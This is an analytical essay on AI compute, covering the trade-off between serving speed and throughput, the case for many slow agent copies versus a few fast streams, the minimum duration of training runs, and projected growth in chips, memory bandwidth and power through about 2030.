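In *Human-less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much output a server loses by keeping response times short. They ran Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H20 GPUs. The requests imitated those from AI agents, programs in which a model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search or a software test, and reads the result. Nobody is waiting for the first word of each response in such work, but servers usually treat these requests as if somebody were.

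A server that reads a long prompt all at once delays every other stream. Most servers therefore split prompts into chunks and let the other streams generate tokens between chunks. Small chunks keep the delays short, but the GPU must reread the weights for each one. The next table compares the output with 512-token chunks, the smallest tested, to the output without chunking.

| Context (tokens) | Tokens per second, no chunks | Tokens per second, smallest chunks | Loss |
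|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,440 | 15% |
| 32,000 | 5,820 | 3,490 | 40% |
| 64,000 | 5,130 | 2,050 | 60% |

The study's summary gives losses of 60 to 93 percent, but the higher figures come from other papers. At a more typical chunk size of 8,192 tokens, output at the longest context fell from 5,130 to 4,260, a loss of 17 percent. The study reports this as 20.4 percent, which is the gain from removing the chunks. Under a lighter load that imitated human users, the loss was only about 2 percent because the GPUs had spare capacity.

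In return for this loss, the streams start sooner but do not run faster. Without chunks, output peaked with 128 sessions at about 40 tokens per second each. With the smallest chunks, it peaked with about 64 sessions at 32 each. Guaranteeing a generation speed also reduces output. Lian and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that a guarantee of one token every 50 milliseconds, or 20 per second, reduces output by 60 to 80 percent, and a guarantee of about 50 per second reduces it by 85 to 93 percent. On real servers, raising the speed evidently starts to reduce output much sooner than the idealized formula predicts.

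Lian and colleagues argue that an agent only needs to finish its whole job quickly, and that with many agents this depends mainly on throughput. That is right for an operator with a thousand jobs to finish by morning. It is less convincing for one urgent job, because an agent that makes 50 requests in a row has to wait for each one. If each request takes two seconds to start, the job spends 100 seconds waiting, however many other jobs the server is running.

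### When many slow copies match one fast one

Suppose a job consists of 12,000 separate tasks of 20,000 tokens each, such as summarizing 12,000 reports. One stream at 776 tokens per second would need 3.6 days. Twelve thousand streams at 28 tokens per second would finish in 12 minutes. If the same 240 million tokens instead formed a single chain, with every step depending on the last, the fast stream would still take 3.6 days, but a slow one would take 99 days and the other 11,999 would be idle.

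Most large jobs mix serial and parallel work. If a fraction f of the tokens has to come in order and the rest divides freely, the slow copies need about f × 99 days, plus a few minutes. They beat the fast stream as long as f is below 28/776, or 3.6 percent. That limit is strict, but a more moderate arrangement loosens it considerably. A thousand streams at 286 tokens per second beat a single fast one whenever less than about 39 percent of the work is serial.

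Searching for a solution suits slow copies well if checking an answer is cheap. Let each attempt succeed with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.01, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63 percent with 100 attempts and 99 percent with 460. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, the fast stream needs an average of 43 minutes to find a solution, while the slow copies almost certainly have one after 12 minutes. But a person or program still has to identify the correct answer. A program can test 12,000 pieces of code quickly, whereas a person who spends five minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours.

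Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are not independent. A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If any two of n estimates have a correlation of r, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r = 0.1, a hundred copies are worth 9.2 independent ones, and even 12,000 are worth slightly less than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a law of this general kind for teams of agents, with two parameters that a small pilot can estimate. One of them determines whether extra agents keep adding independent evidence or run into a hard ceiling. (The name comes from an old finding that people pull less hard on a rope when more of them are pulling.) Using different models or giving the copies different instructions may lower the correlation.

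### Results from teams of agents

Controlled experiments show that dividing work among agents improves performance on some tasks and substantially worsens it on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, and gave each team about the same total computation as a single agent. In some teams, a lead agent divided the work and checked the results. In others, the agents discussed the problem among themselves or worked without contact.

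Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent completed 35 percent of these tasks, and teams with a lead agent completed 63 percent, an improvement of 81 percent. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and none of them needed the others' results to begin.

In a planning test based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages about the results.

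Across all the tasks, using teams instead of single agents changed performance by an average of −0.3 percent. Teams were 2 to 15 percent worse at fixing real software problems, although programming is often given as the natural use for large numbers of agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This threshold is uncertain because it comes from dividing two fitted numbers, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a set of office tasks, teams that discussed the problem did 6 percent better than single agents, even though single agents succeeded 63 percent of the time.

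Other comparisons also found that having agents work together often doesn't help on reasoning problems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. With equal budgets of reasoning tokens, the single agent did at least as well as the teams, unless the researchers made its context harder to use. According to *PACE* (2026), a comparison of 23 models in 5,500 runs found that debate between agents often does no better than a majority vote among separate answers. Another study found that reaching consensus used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting one agent correct itself, with no gain in accuracy.

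These results are limited evidence about the effect of adding chips. The experiments divided a fixed computation budget, so each member of a team got less computation than the single agent did, whereas an operator with spare chips can give every member a full budget. The teams of Kim and colleagues also had at most four agents, and the results give success rates, not the time taken. A team that succeeded as often as a single agent but finished in a third of the time would count as no improvement. Finally, the experiments joined together the answers of agents that worked without contact, without a vote or check, so those agents' poor results are only weak evidence about searches where each answer can be tested with little computation.

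A much larger example is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. One engineer completed the 535,496-line port in 11 days using about 50 agent workflows. Translating an existing program suits parallel agents because many parts can be translated separately and the old program shows what the new one should do.

At about ten tokens per line, one stream running at 54 tokens per second could have written that much code in 28 hours, about a tenth of the 11 days the project took. Most of the time must have gone on other things, presumably reading the old code, testing, repairs and waiting. Extra agents may have shortened those stages a good deal, but we can't tell how much unless a single agent does the same port for comparison.

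The number of agents can also grow well beyond 50. An Anthropic platform has run roughly 30,000 agents at once. On the idealized figures for Llama 405B, about 320 chips could run 30,000 streams with short contexts, at 28 tokens per second each. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the same number of streams would need about 10,000 chips. Running that many agents is clearly practical, but we can't tell from the count alone how much of their work was useful or how soon any of it was finished.

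### Whether serial speed or numbers will matter more

Some writers expect faster streams to matter far more than extra copies. They argue that ideas build on earlier ideas, and that a researcher who learns from each failed attempt will choose a better next one. A thousand copies that start at the same time can't learn from one another's failures until the first round is over. History seems to offer some support, since ten years of research reliably produce more than one year does, but a country with ten times the population doesn't reliably produce ten times the discoveries. Trying more answers to the same problem also has diminishing returns, and each further gain may take ten times as many attempts.

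The opposite view favors running more copies. People have always made progress by adding more people, since nobody could make a researcher think faster. Adding copies also costs much less than adding speed. Many jobs that look serial can be rearranged so that parts of them run in parallel. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes one worker 999 steps, but if many workers add pairs of numbers, then pairs of the results, they finish in ten rounds. And where each test takes days, as in much of biology, faster thinking between tests saves little time, while more copies can plan and interpret many tests at once.

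I think the history of research is weak evidence for either side. Ten years of research include experiments, new instruments and newly trained people, so they don't isolate the effect of longer thinking. A larger human population also differs from more copies of an AI, because copies can start with the same knowledge and need no schooling.

The trade-off between the speed and number of streams is also less stark than the argument suggests. For short contexts, an operator can run a thousand streams, each at more than a third of the top speed. The trade-off is sharper for long projects, because an agent that has worked on something for days usually has a long context. At 128,000 tokens, the same chips can run ten streams at 495 tokens per second each or a hundred at 126, so running faster streams means running far fewer of them. Agents could partly avoid this by keeping short notes instead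 of a full record, but they might lose something they need later.

### How short a training run can be

Extra chips can also shorten training. The software averages the error over a batch of text (not a group of users' streams, as in serving) and then adjusts all the weights once. Doubling the batch lets twice as many chips work at once and makes each adjustment more accurate, so the model needs fewer adjustments. Beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, the average is already accurate enough that more text per adjustment hardly helps.

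Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an approximate rule from earlier work. If B is the critical batch size and b the actual one, then

improvement per adjustment = largest possible improvement / (1 + B/b)

At a batch size of b = B, each adjustment achieves half of the largest possible improvement. At four times that batch size, it achieves 80 percent. The run then needs fewer adjustments by a factor of 1.6, but each uses four times as much text, so the total computation rises to 2.5 times as much. Even an unlimited batch could only halve the number of adjustments needed at b = B.

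The adjustments must follow one another, and so must the layers within each of them. This sets a minimum duration that no number of chips can reduce. Take a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on a model that uses all its weights for every token. By a common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, this means about 2 trillion weights and 41 trillion tokens. With the assumptions that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually make:

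- A batch of 4 million tokens gives 41 trillion / 4 million = 10.2 million adjustments.
- Each adjustment takes 400 matrix multiplications in a row (100 blocks of layers, with two multiplications each on the way forward and two on the way back).
- At 9 microseconds for each multiplication and the communication that goes with it, one adjustment takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
- The whole run takes at least 10.2 million × 3.6 milliseconds, or about 10 hours.

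Nobody would train a model this way, because finishing in 10 hours would take about 14 million H100 GPUs even at full efficiency, and efficiency would in fact be low. Long before a run reaches this minimum, the chips start to spend their time exchanging data. With more GPUs, each gets a smaller block of work, and the data it must exchange shrinks more slowly than the arithmetic. Efficiency typically falls with the cube root of the number of GPUs, so eight times as many make the run only four times as fast. Once the fixed delays dominate, adding GPUs no longer makes the run faster.

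Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month run on H100 systems with ordinary links between machines can reach about 2 × 10^28 operations before efficiency drops substantially. This limit grows with the square of the run's duration, because a run four times as large has twice as many weights and twice as many tokens. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is 40 times smaller, so it would need about 1/√40 of three months, or 14 days. Finishing in that time would take about 400,000 H100s running at their full rated speed.

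The authors mainly wanted to know how large training runs could get. In 2024, they expected runs to reach 10^28 operations in about three years if recent growth continued, and an absolute limit of about 10^31 in about seven. They thought better links between chips could raise these limits by at most a factor of 100, and that going further would take larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers. They stressed that the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because the possible size depends on the square of several uncertain quantities.

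The batch size is the most important of these. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it would grow slowly, with the sixth root of the computation used for training. Another result from 2024, which *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) adopted for its own experiments, has it growing much faster:

critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

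For 41 trillion tokens, the rule gives a batch of about 57 million tokens, 14 times the 4 million assumed above. The minimum duration would fall from 10 hours to about 43 minutes, and the shortest efficient run from 14 days to one. But the largest run in the 2025 paper used 152 billion tokens, so this applies the rule to about 270 times as much data. An efficient one-day run would also need almost 6 million H100s. For anyone with fewer, the number of chips determines the duration, regardless of the critical batch size.

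Chips can also go into training a larger model on more data. Such a model generates each token more slowly, but it may still finish a task sooner if it needs fewer tokens or fails less often.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely, adds another serial step that these estimates leave out. If each adjustment must wait for an attempt of 100,000 tokens, a thousand adjustments take 21 days at 54 tokens per second and a day and a half at 750. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new attempts before the old ones finish, but those attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model. More chips allow more attempts per adjustment, but the longest attempt finishes sooner only if its tokens are generated faster.

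## Projecting chips, memory and power

The speed of a stream, the number of streams and the length of a training run all depend on hardware that improves every year. A forecast needs a separate growth rate for each hardware input because the rates are very different. The memory bandwidth of a leading GPU has grown by a factor of about 1.3 a year over the past decade. The combined bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown by a factor of about four a year since 2022, mostly because companies have bought many more chips.

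### The largest AI systems from 2019 to 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. They included a system if it used chips suited to AI training, stood on a single campus, and had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest system of its day. They then fitted a growth rate to each property, using the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened.

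| Property of the leading systems | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit operations per second) | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| Hardware cost | 1.9 times | 1.8–2.1 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25–1.43 |

Performance here means the combined rated maximum of all the chips in the system. More chips and better chips contributed about equally to its growth, each by a factor of about 1.6, for a total of about 2.5. Extending these trends to June 2030 gives a system with 2 million chips that performs 2 × 10^22 operations per second, costs $200 billion and draws 9 gigawatts (GW), the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

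Comparing only the first and last record holders gives lower rates. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 GPUs and 13 megawatts of power. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 GPUs and about 300 megawatts. Colossus had about 57 times Summit's performance, which works out at 1.9 times a year instead of 2.5, and the number of chips grew 1.4 times a year instead of 1.6. (A footnote in the paper puts Summit's performance at 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second. The exponent should evidently be 18, because the paper also states that Colossus was over 50 times as fast.)

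The gap arises because Summit and several other scientific machines of 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that including such early systems would probably lower the growth rate for chip numbers. Their data also cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so 2.5 times a year is a reasonable central figure, but the range around it is too narrow.

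### The largest sites in 2026

Capacity at the largest sites has grown faster since then. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, a 3.3-fold increase each year. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would have the same computing power, so that it can compare sites that use different chips.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
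|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still named Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in the world. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts it at 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs, both from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each is equivalent to a little over two H100s, so the 550,000 GPUs come to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, close to Epoch's projection. Epoch also expected three other sites to reach about a million by mid-November: Meta's Prometheus, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, and a site in Cedar Rapids.

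The projected sites imply slower growth. An increase from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028 is a doubling every ten months, while doubling every seven months would give 6.5 million. But companies may still add sites that aren't on the list. Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents by that October, so a company building at a similar speed could start a site in 2027 and have part of it running by 2028.

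The largest site contains less than a tenth of the world's AI capacity. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks had together passed 15 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW by January. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total grew faster because it started small and sales surged roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales continue to grow 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will approach that rate. It is already close, with total capacity in 8-bit operations rising 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

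### Arithmetic, bandwidth and delay

The rated arithmetic speed of chips has usually grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold, a factor of 1.55 a year, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, a factor of 1.33 a year. They expect the gap to keep widening.

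The next table compares recent chip generations. The bandwidths of the H100, H200 and B200 come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which also gives the B200's 4-bit arithmetic rate. The B200 runs 16-bit arithmetic at a quarter of that rate.

| Nvidia GPU | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
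| H100 | 1,000 | 3.35 | 299 |
| H200 | 1,000 | 4.8 | 208 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |
| Rubin | – | 21.5 | – |

From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic speed tripled while memory bandwidth grew only 1.7-fold. From the H100 to the B200, bandwidth grew slightly more than arithmetic speed, so the gap stopped widening, at least for 16-bit numbers. Rubin's bandwidth is 2.7 times the B200's.

OpenAI has gone further with Jalapeño, an inference-only chip it developed with Broadcom. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip has 15.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth and performs 3.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. That is about 220 operations per byte, compared with about 560 for the B200. Designers can evidently provide more bandwidth relative to compute when a chip doesn't also have to train models.

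The growth rate of memory bandwidth depends on the period. Ma and Patterson list the memory used in each GPU generation. Multiplying the number of memory stacks by the maximum speed of each gives 1.2 TB/s for 2016 memory and 16.4 TB/s for 2026 memory, which is growth by a factor of 1.3 a year. Between the H100 and Rubin, whose memory types date from 2022 and 2026, the bandwidth of the actual chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. This rate is higher partly because Rubin's memory runs faster than the maximum in Ma and Patterson's list.

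Synchronization latency has no comparable record from which to calculate a growth rate. The estimates used earlier range from 0.2 to 10.8 microseconds for hardware from roughly the same period, so a forecaster has to assume a value and state it.

### Why total capacity grows faster than stream speed

If the performance of the largest system grows by a factor of 2.5 each year for another three years, it would be about 16 times as high (2.5³), with roughly four times as many chips, each doing four times as much arithmetic. An operator can run more copies on the extra chips and use the extra arithmetic for larger batches. A single stream gains little from either because its speed is limited by memory and delays.

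Under the cube-root rule, a tenfold rise in memory bandwidth makes a stream only about 2.2 times as fast. That rise takes almost nine years if bandwidth grows 1.3 times a year, and five years if it grows 1.6 times. During the three years in which the largest system becomes 16 times as powerful, faster memory would speed up each stream by only 30 to 60 percent.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index separates these effects well. It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and adds about 1,000 more. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Epoch's results, one GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. The GB300's memory bandwidth is only 1.7 times as high, which would speed up a single stream by about 19 percent if the delays stayed the same.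 The rest of the gain comes from properties that mostly help a chip serve more agents, such as more memory and faster low-precision arithmetic, although the GB300's faster links could also speed up a stream.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped worldwide since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total is growing 4.1-fold a year. A 128-chip system like the one discussed earlier has 512 TB/s and can run about 380 streams of Llama 405B with long contexts, at 42 tokens per second each. The world's chips have the bandwidth of about 137,000 such systems, enough for 52 million streams. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the software is perfect and that every chip is in use. Another year of growth at the same rate would raise the limit to 213 million streams, each still running at about 42 tokens per second.

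These growth rates apply to GPUs that keep their weights in HBM. A single design change can raise stream speed more than a decade of faster HBM. Amazon's Trainium3SR, which adds SRAM chips to the existing Trainium3, runs a programming model at up to 2,200 tokens per second, about five times its speed on Trainium3 alone, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. Ten years of HBM growth at 1.3 times a year would yield a factor of 2.4.

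### Four directions for faster inference hardware

Ma and Patterson, both at Google, recommend four kinds of hardware research for inference. Some would speed up a stream, while others would mainly let a system hold larger models or serve more users. The table lists two stacking designs separately because their effects differ.

| Direction | Effect on stream speed | Effect on capacity | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
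| High-bandwidth flash | Little | About ten times the memory | SanDisk and SK hynix are developing it |
| Processors close to memory | Higher if the memory is fast | More work per watt | On sale for ordinary memory |
| Logic in the base of an HBM stack | Little | More work per watt | Research proposals |
| Custom stacking of memory on processors | Higher | Depends on the design | Concepts |
| Low-latency links | Higher | Little | Partly on sale |

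High-bandwidth flash uses the kind of memory found in solid-state drives, stacked like HBM. One stack would hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack, but would read at the same speed, 1,638 GB per second. Reading a full flash stack would therefore take 0.31 seconds, so a model that filled the stack and used all its weights for every token could generate only about three tokens per second. Flash suits mixture-of-experts models better, because they use only a small part of their weights for each token.

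Flash also wears out under frequent writes, so it cannot hold the KV cache of an active stream. A flash read takes microseconds to begin, whereas an HBM read takes less than a tenth of a microsecond. Flash could still increase speed a little by letting a large model run on fewer chips, but the fastest arrangement usually needs many chips for their bandwidth anyway.

Putting processors close to memory shortens the distance data travels. In one version, processing-in-memory, each memory chip contains small processors. This can give five to ten times the bandwidth per watt of standard memory, but the software has to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. Ma and Patterson consider this impractical for language models in data centres. They prefer placing separate processor and memory chips next to each other, which gives two to five times the standard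 bandwidth per watt and allows pieces about a thousand times larger. Samsung and Marvell have attached processors to commercial memory in this way, but the memory was of the ordinary kind, and one such module reads 51 GB per second, a thirtieth of the rate of an HBM4 stack.

The most direct way to raise bandwidth is to stack memory on top of a processor and connect the two with many vertical wires. Only putting logic into the base of an existing HBM stack reduces the power needed to move data to a half to a third, but bandwidth stays the same because the interface doesn't change. A custom design with more wires can raise bandwidth. The main obstacle is heat, because a stack has less surface from which to remove it. Running the processor at a lower clock rate would help, and would slow generation little because the processor's arithmetic units are mostly idle during generation.

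Low-latency links would matter most once memory is fast, as in the earlier estimate for HBM4. Networks with fewer steps between chips reduce the delay, and so do switches that add up partial results while passing them on. Nvidia already sells such switches. Ma and Patterson also suggest replacing a late message with old or made-up data when the model can tolerate the error, so that one slow chip doesn't delay all the others.

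Jalapeño offers some evidence that better links and data movement work in practice. Each of its 64 groups of cores has its own share of the memory, and a dedicated network moves data between the groups. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports OpenAI's claim that requests finish 1.7 to 3.6 times sooner on Jalapeño than on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI did not compare Jalapeño with Rubin. In its main comparisons, both chips generated one token per pass. Operators of Nvidia systems commonly generate several, so the practical advantage is probably smaller. OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026.

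### Hard-wired models, optical links and neuromorphic chips

Gwern proposes building a model's weights into the circuits of a chip. This would remove the time spent reading the weights, but not the delays between chips, so it suits small models that fit on one chip or a few.

Each new model would also need a new chip. OpenAI took nine months to get Jalapeño from a description of its circuits to a design ready for manufacturing, but the company replaced GPT-5.6 Sol on its Ultrafast service within about two months. A manufacturer could save time by keeping most of the design and changing only the parts that store weights, but the model would still have to stay useful long enough to repay the cost. The proposal is weak support for a forecast because it lacks measurements.

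Optical links carry data as light instead of electrical signals. They can connect more chips over longer distances, but they do not shorten synchronization much within a rack. Light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in glass fibre, so it takes 1.5 microseconds to cover 300 metres but only about 10 nanoseconds to cover the two metres or so between the farthest chips in a rack. Most of the remaining delay comes from starting the transfer, passing through switches and waiting for other chips. Optical links would speed up synchronization if they allowed a network with fewer switches.

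Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons, which send a pulse only when they have a signal to pass on, and photonic chips calculate with light. Patel and Singh (2026) reviewed both in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* and concluded that neither is ready for production at the scale of frontier models. These chips attract interest partly because they could save energy. Fetching a 64-bit number from external memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times as much as calculating with it. But keeping data close to conventional processors also saves that energy and is much nearer to production, so a forecast for the next few years should give little weight to neuromorphic and photonic chips.

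### How memory, power and money limit growth

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the input most clearly in short supply. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron have sold all the HBM they can make through 2027, and SK hynix's chief executive has warned that 2027 will be the worst year. AI chips used more than 90 percent of HBM production in 2025, so further growth has to come almost entirely from new production. HBM uses about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory of the same capacity. Between 2023 and 2025, its price per gigabyte rose 35 percent, while ordinary memory became much cheaper.

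Progress on the memory chips themselves has also slowed. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a memory chip every three to six years, but the quadrupling that began in 2014 will take more than ten. In the long run, new factories should ease the shortage. Flash and SRAM can replace some HBM, and models can be designed to need less of it. Patel and Singh describe a method from DeepSeek that shrinks the KV cache by roughly a factor of ten with little or no loss of quality, so the same memory could hold many more long contexts.

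There is less evidence that power already limits total computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. But Pilz and colleagues expected power to become the main constraint by 2030, because no existing industrial site uses anything close to 9 GW. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency projection that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, which means growing by a factor of about 1.25 a year. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.34 a year, computing capacity could then grow by a factor of only 1.7 a year. For capacity to keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year until 2030, electricity use would have to be far higher than projected, or efficiency would have to improve much faster.

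A company also has to get power to its site. Epoch's entries for Hyperion begin in December 2024 and show no computing capacity before January 2028, so that site will take at least three years, whereas Colossus 2 had its first chips running within eight months. Because sites can take this long, a forecast for 2028 depends partly on decisions companies have already made. The entries don't separate time spent waiting for a grid connection from construction time, so they don't show whether grid connections are delaying either site.

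Splitting work across several sites relieves the local limits. This is easy when serving users, because separate streams do not need to communicate. Training is harder to split, though Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do so increasingly often. Operators can also get more tokens from the same power by running larger batches. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM4 reads about 41 GB per joule, so reading Llama 405B's weights once takes about 10 joules. A single stream uses about 10 joules per token, while a batch of 100 uses about a tenth of a joule per token, plus the energy for reading the contexts. A shortage of power therefore gives operators a reason to run many slow streams instead of a few fast ones.

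Money may become a limit sooner than power. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or spend their reserves to keep building. OpenAI already relies on outside support, including an agreement by Nvidia to guarantee up to $105 billion of financing for OpenAI's data centres.

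Spending by the AI developers has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Demand could support further growth, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The performance a dollar buys has also risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, even if budgets stopped growing, companies would get 3.3 times as much performance for the same money after three years.

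### How extrapolations go wrong

A growth rate is misleading if it compares one chip's actual performance with a later chip's rated maximum. Pilz and colleagues assume that training uses about 40 percent of a system's rated performance, so an H100 rated at about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second would sustain about 400 trillion. Comparing that with the B200's rated maximum of 2,250 trillion suggests a 5.6-fold improvement, but rated performance rose only 2.25 times.

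Even two rated maximums may not be comparable. Tom's Hardware compares Jalapeño's 3.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second with 10 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra. The Nvidia figure is more than twice what the B200's ordinary rating implies, so it probably applies only when half the weights are zero and the chip skips them. If so, Nvidia's advantage would be about half as large on a model without those zeros. Epoch's inference index is also a calculated maximum, and when Epoch checked it with the open model Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

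Fitting a trend to one product cycle can cause a larger error. Serving capacity rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, the largest recent step, and Epoch expects the next step, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200, to be about 2.2-fold. Two more eightfold steps would multiply capacity by 64, while two 2.2-fold steps would multiply it by less than five. Performance per dollar also rose unevenly, staying nearly flat until mid-2024 and then doubling as buyers switched to Blackwell. A forecaster could have found no growth or very fast growth, depending on which period they chose.

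Software is another source of error. Hardwareluxx reports that Nvidia's results in a standard training benchmark improved by 20 to 85 percent between rounds on unchanged hardware, and AMD's by about 20 percent. Anyone who measures a new chip with new software and attributes the whole improvement to the chip will overstate hardware growth. Adding a separate software forecast would then count the software gain twice.

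## Measuring what sensors can supply and what models learn from it

More chips are useful only if they have data to process, and cameras, microphones, robots and scientific instruments already produce more than people could ever look at. A sensor stream is the continuous flow of measurements from such a device. Simple arithmetic gives the number of streams a data centre can process, which depends mostly on how much detail the model processes from each one.

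### From pixels to chips

Consider a camera that sends one colour image per second, with 256 pixels on each side and 24 bits per pixel. Five steps turn its output into a number of chips:

- Raw data: 256 × 256 × 24 = 1.57 million bits per frame.
- Compressed data: about 66,000 bits per frame, if compression leaves 1 bit per pixel.
- Tokens: cutting the frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens.
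- Arithmetic: a model with 10 billion active weights performs about 20 billion operations per token, or 5.12 trillion per frame.
- Chips: a chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second can follow 195 such cameras.

A million cameras produce 256 million tokens per second. To read them, the model needs 5.12 × 10^18 operations per second, which takes 5,120 chips running at 10^15 operations per second each. A billion cameras would need 5.12 million of these chips, or 12.8 million H100s, since an H100 sustains only about 0.4 × 10^15 operations per second. That many H100s would be most of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026.

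Dividing operations by arithmetic rate works here, unlike for a single stream of text, because frames from many cameras form a large batch.

The figure of 256 tokens is realistic for small images. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model from Meta that represents a frame of this size as a 16 by 16 grid when it controls a robot. Each square becomes a list of 1,408 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one frame takes up 5.8 million bits inside the model, almost four times as much as the raw image. Turning an image into tokens therefore cuts the number of items the model has to process, from 65,536 pixels to 256 tokens, but doesn't compress the image in the ordinary sense.

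Other reasonable assumptions change the answer enormously. Each row below changes only what it names:

| Version of the example | Tokens per second per camera | Chips for a million cameras |
|---|---|---|
| One frame per minute | 4.3 | 85 |
| Model with 1 billion active weights | 256 | 512 |
| Original example | 256 | 5,120 |
| 30 frames per second | 7,680 | 154,000 |
| Full HD image (1,920 × 1,080 pixels) | 8,100 | 162,000 |
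| Full HD at 30 frames per second | 243,000 | 4.9 million |

V-JEPA 2 combines each pair of successive video frames into one set of tokens, which would halve the last figure. A claim that AI could watch a million cameras still means little without a frame rate, a resolution and a model size.

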